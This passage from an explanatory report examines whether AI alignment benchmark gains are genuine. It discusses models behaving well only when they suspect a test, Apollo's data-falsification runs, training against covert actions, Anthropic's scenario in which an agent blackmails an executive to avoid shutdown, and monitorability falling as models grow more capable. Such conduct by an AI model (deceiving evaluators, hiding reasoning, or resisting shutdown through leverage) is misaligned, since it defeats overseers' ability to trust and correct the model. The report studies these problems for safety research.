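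### How a better score can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate *r* in the rest. The measured rate is then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If *a* rises, the measured rate falls even though behaviour in real use stays the same.

In the replayed coding tasks, Astra wrote in 9.6% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By this formula, the difference would lower Astra's rate of serious flags by about 7%, but the rate fell by 53%. It fell by about 57% when OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model had mentioned a test. The models' stated awareness of being tested therefore explains very little of the gain.

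Silent awareness is harder to rule out. It would have to occur in about half of the replays to halve the flags by itself. That share seems high, because when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell replays from the original records, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra writes down less of its reasoning, so the decline in monitorability also weakens this check.

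Awareness of being tested is common in more artificial tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra work on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be a large improvement if Astra behaved the same way when it did not suspect a test. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in half of the samples at its highest effort setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

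An earlier success had the same problem. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published an experiment in which they trained o3 and o4-mini to consult rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, before acting. Covert actions became much rarer, even in situations unlike those in training. But the trained models also more often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement was probably specific to tests.

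Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment have a similar weakness. In the best-known one, an agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. Anthropic has reported falling rates of harmful conduct in newer Claude models. But the scenario has been famous since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

Training can also improve only the behaviour that the test measures. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, so they used several. They didn't check whether their improvements would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model goes through.

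Another possibility is that a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, so its scores would rise even if nobody worked on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", their term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They used principal component analysis, as Epoch did, to reduce many capability benchmarks to one general score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it across models. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. General ability poorly explains the results on scope and monitorability, because GPT-6.1 Astra got worse on scope while getting better at its work, and monitorability fell as ability rose.

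### Trainable like other skills, or different in kind

On one view, alignment properties are like any other neglected capability. Developers do badly at them until they build tests and training tasks, and then improve quickly. Sycophancy in GPT-5, the ten failures and most of Astra's results fit this view. Supporters can also point out that incidents supply new tests. For example, the planted shortcut in the hacking exercises came directly from the Hugging Face attack. Astra never took it, although OpenAI says it did not train Astra on that situation.

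The opposing view is that developers want a model that behaves well when nobody is testing it, but can reward only the behavior they observe. This isn't a problem on OSWorld, where success depends on whether a file is in the right state, not on why the model put it there. But an agent that respects a warning only because it suspects a test gets the same reward as one that would respect it anyway.

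*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to automated research. Much alignment work is vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then trust a model that is not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

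Rare failures also matter much more for alignment than in most tests of ability. None of OpenAI's 54,218 replayed runs was flagged at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule used for self-driving cars, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about one such action in 18,000 runs. If agents carried out a hypothetical million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 55 such actions daily. The replays can't show whether the true rate is that high or much lower.

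Both views seem partly correct. The evidence favors the first view on failures that developers can describe and provoke. The second view is stronger on monitorability and on deliberate deception that a model would conceal. Scope violations fall in between, because developers can test for known kinds but agents keep finding new ones.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide how far the first view extends:

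- *Serious incidents per million real tasks, over several generations of models.* If these fall as fast as the test scores suggest, the tests measure something real. Developers would have to apply the same monitor to old and new models, since a better monitor finds more incidents.
- *Further training on unrelated work.* A developer could take a model with a successful fix, train it heavily to finish difficult tasks, and test it again. The first view predicts that the fix would mostly last, or that a little more training would restore it.
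- *Planted faults.* One team could secretly train a bad habit into a model and ask another to align it without saying what the habit is. Success would show that alignment training can remove problems nobody has described.
- *Control over test awareness.* Researchers could alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether misbehaviour returns.

Outsiders would need access to models and records for most of this. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models' alignment and its monitoring systems from inside the company.
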